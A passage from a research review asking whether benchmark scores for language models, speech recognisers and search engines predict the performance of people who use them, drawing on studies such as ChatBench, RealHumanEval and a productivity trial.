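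Medical students probably know which findings to give a model and can rule out some of its wrong suggestions. But medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will help. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. The physicians may have had less to gain than students who had no idea what the disease was.

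### Turning a benchmark into a conversation

The medical trials compare people with models. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) instead measured how much of the difference in performance between two models remains when people use them. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgements from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b each answered every question 50 times on their own. Hundreds of online workers then answered the questions with the help of one of the two models, phrasing their messages however they liked.

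GPT-4o's average score was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's when the models worked alone. The difference was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among people who first tried the question themselves. The benchmark therefore ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated the difference for users.

One reason is that most conversations didn't resemble the benchmark. The user entered roughly the original question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. If the choice of model mattered only in those conversations, the difference would shrink to 0.34 × 25, or 8.5 points. That is close to what Chang and colleagues found, but the match is partly luck, because the model must have mattered in some other conversations too.

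Some users got a question wrong even though the model had answered it correctly all 50 times when tested alone. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of these errors did not come from users ignoring a correct answer. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related question or left something out.

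Users could also correct a model. Users working with Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. Users working with GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes for them to correct, did better than GPT-4o alone on 15% and worse on 57%.

For single questions, the models' accuracy and the users' accuracy had a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if users' answers had followed the models' accuracy, so random variation in the users' results explains only a little of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

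A more realistic benchmark predicted users' results better. Many leaderboards require a model to answer with a single letter, and these scores differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer freely reduced the average difference to 10 points.

Chang and colleagues then trained a language model on real conversations to play the user. On questions it had not seen in training, its results correlated with those of real users at 0.63 and 0.65, up from 0.41 and 0.39 before training. But testing Llama alone with free-text answers had already reached 0.61, so the simulated user added little for that model. The simulated user was also trained and tested with the same two chatbots, so it is unclear whether it can predict results with a new one. Favre and colleagues left the same question open for new tasks.

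### Faster work, but not always better work

Many programmers use language models every day, which makes programming a more typical use than answering exam questions. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, mostly computing students, 35 minutes to complete short programming tasks. Some had no AI help, and the others had one of seven models, which either answered questions in a chat window or suggested code as the participant typed.

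People without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those using CodeLlama-7b, the weakest family of models, took about 10 seconds longer. People were faster by 64 seconds with the larger CodeLlama-34b, 78 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 60 seconds with GPT-4o, although only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant. The number of tasks people completed did not differ significantly, possibly because the sessions were short.

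People generally worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed weren't proportional to the gains in score. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. That interval includes a substantial gain, so the study doesn't prove that the benefit had levelled off.

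The study also provides evidence on whether ratings can replace performance tests. Programmers worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but they rated it as less helpful and accepted fewer of its suggestions (5% versus 9%). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that programmers liked it less because it often ignored the surrounding code and its chat version was slow to respond. These problems annoyed people without measurably slowing their work. A company that chose between the two models by acceptance rate would probably have picked CodeLlama-7b, even though programmers worked more slowly with it.

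Those models are now old, but a later trial of a wider range found a similar pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without one. Their tasks included revising a report on a company's expansion and analysing the results of an experiment. Experts graded the work on a seven-point scale.

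Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. But newer models did not lead to better work by the people using them, even though the quality of the models' output alone rose steadily with training compute.

Merali concludes that people stop once the work seems good enough. The payment scheme may have encouraged this, because a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a grade of 7. But the average grade was well below 5, so most people had a reason to improve, and the payment scheme can't be the whole explanation. The participants also had only a text chat with limited tools, so the result may not hold for newer systems that carry out whole tasks on their own.

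As in the dialogue experiments, the conclusion depends on what researchers measure. They would conclude that newer models were more useful if they measured only time, but not if they measured only grades.

### What made the difference

The studies differ in too many ways for a formal comparison, but setting them side by side rules out some simple explanations.

| Metric and task | Built from people's performance? | Range tested | Did people's performance follow it? |
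|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Intelligibility Index, hearing speech in noise | Yes | Wide | Yes |
| Modern recognisers' WER, understanding enhanced speech | No | Wide | Yes |
| MAP, finding one document | No | Wide | Not detectably |
| Relevance of first result, finding one document | No | Wide | Yes, by about 19 seconds |
| Average precision, finding many documents | No | Wide | Moderately |
| MMLU score, answering the same questions with a chatbot | No | Two models, 25 points apart | Partly |
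| HumanEval score, programming | No | Wide | Partly for time, not detectably for tasks completed |

Building a metric from human performance seems to help, as the intelligibility index and the trained simulated user suggest. It is not essential, because the modern recognisers' performance closely tracked that of listeners without any training on listeners' mistakes. Human data is also not always enough, since search metrics use relevance judgements from assessors who are not doing the searcher's task.

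A narrow range of scores can explain why the earliest search studies found no relation between metric scores and human performance, but not Turpin and Scholer's result, because their scores covered a very wide range. Their metric rewarded engines for finding every relevant document, while their searchers wanted only one. Scholer did find a relation after changing the metric and keeping the task similar.

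Whether people can make up for poor output also matters. People in a listening test can do little except listen, perhaps more than once, while searchers can skip a bad result or try another query, and programmers can write the code themselves. The best evidence for this explanation is the strong relation Smucker and Jethani found when interaction was limited, although a better test would randomly assign people to a restricted or an unrestricted version of the same search engine.

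A chatbot's output changes with the user's own words, a difficulty mostly absent from the other fields. De Oliveira's listeners heard the same recordings that the recognisers transcribed, but many of the people in *ChatBench* never received the answer that the model had given all 50 times on its own.

Whether users of speech recognition can affect what is said depends on the task. The transcript of a recorded meeting is the same whoever reads it, so its word error rate (WER) at least describes the text that people will use. In a live call, a clerk's questions affect what the caller says next, as the operators' questions did in Skantze's campus experiment. A WER from a fixed set of recordings can't reflect that effect, because the recorded speakers aren't responding to the clerk.
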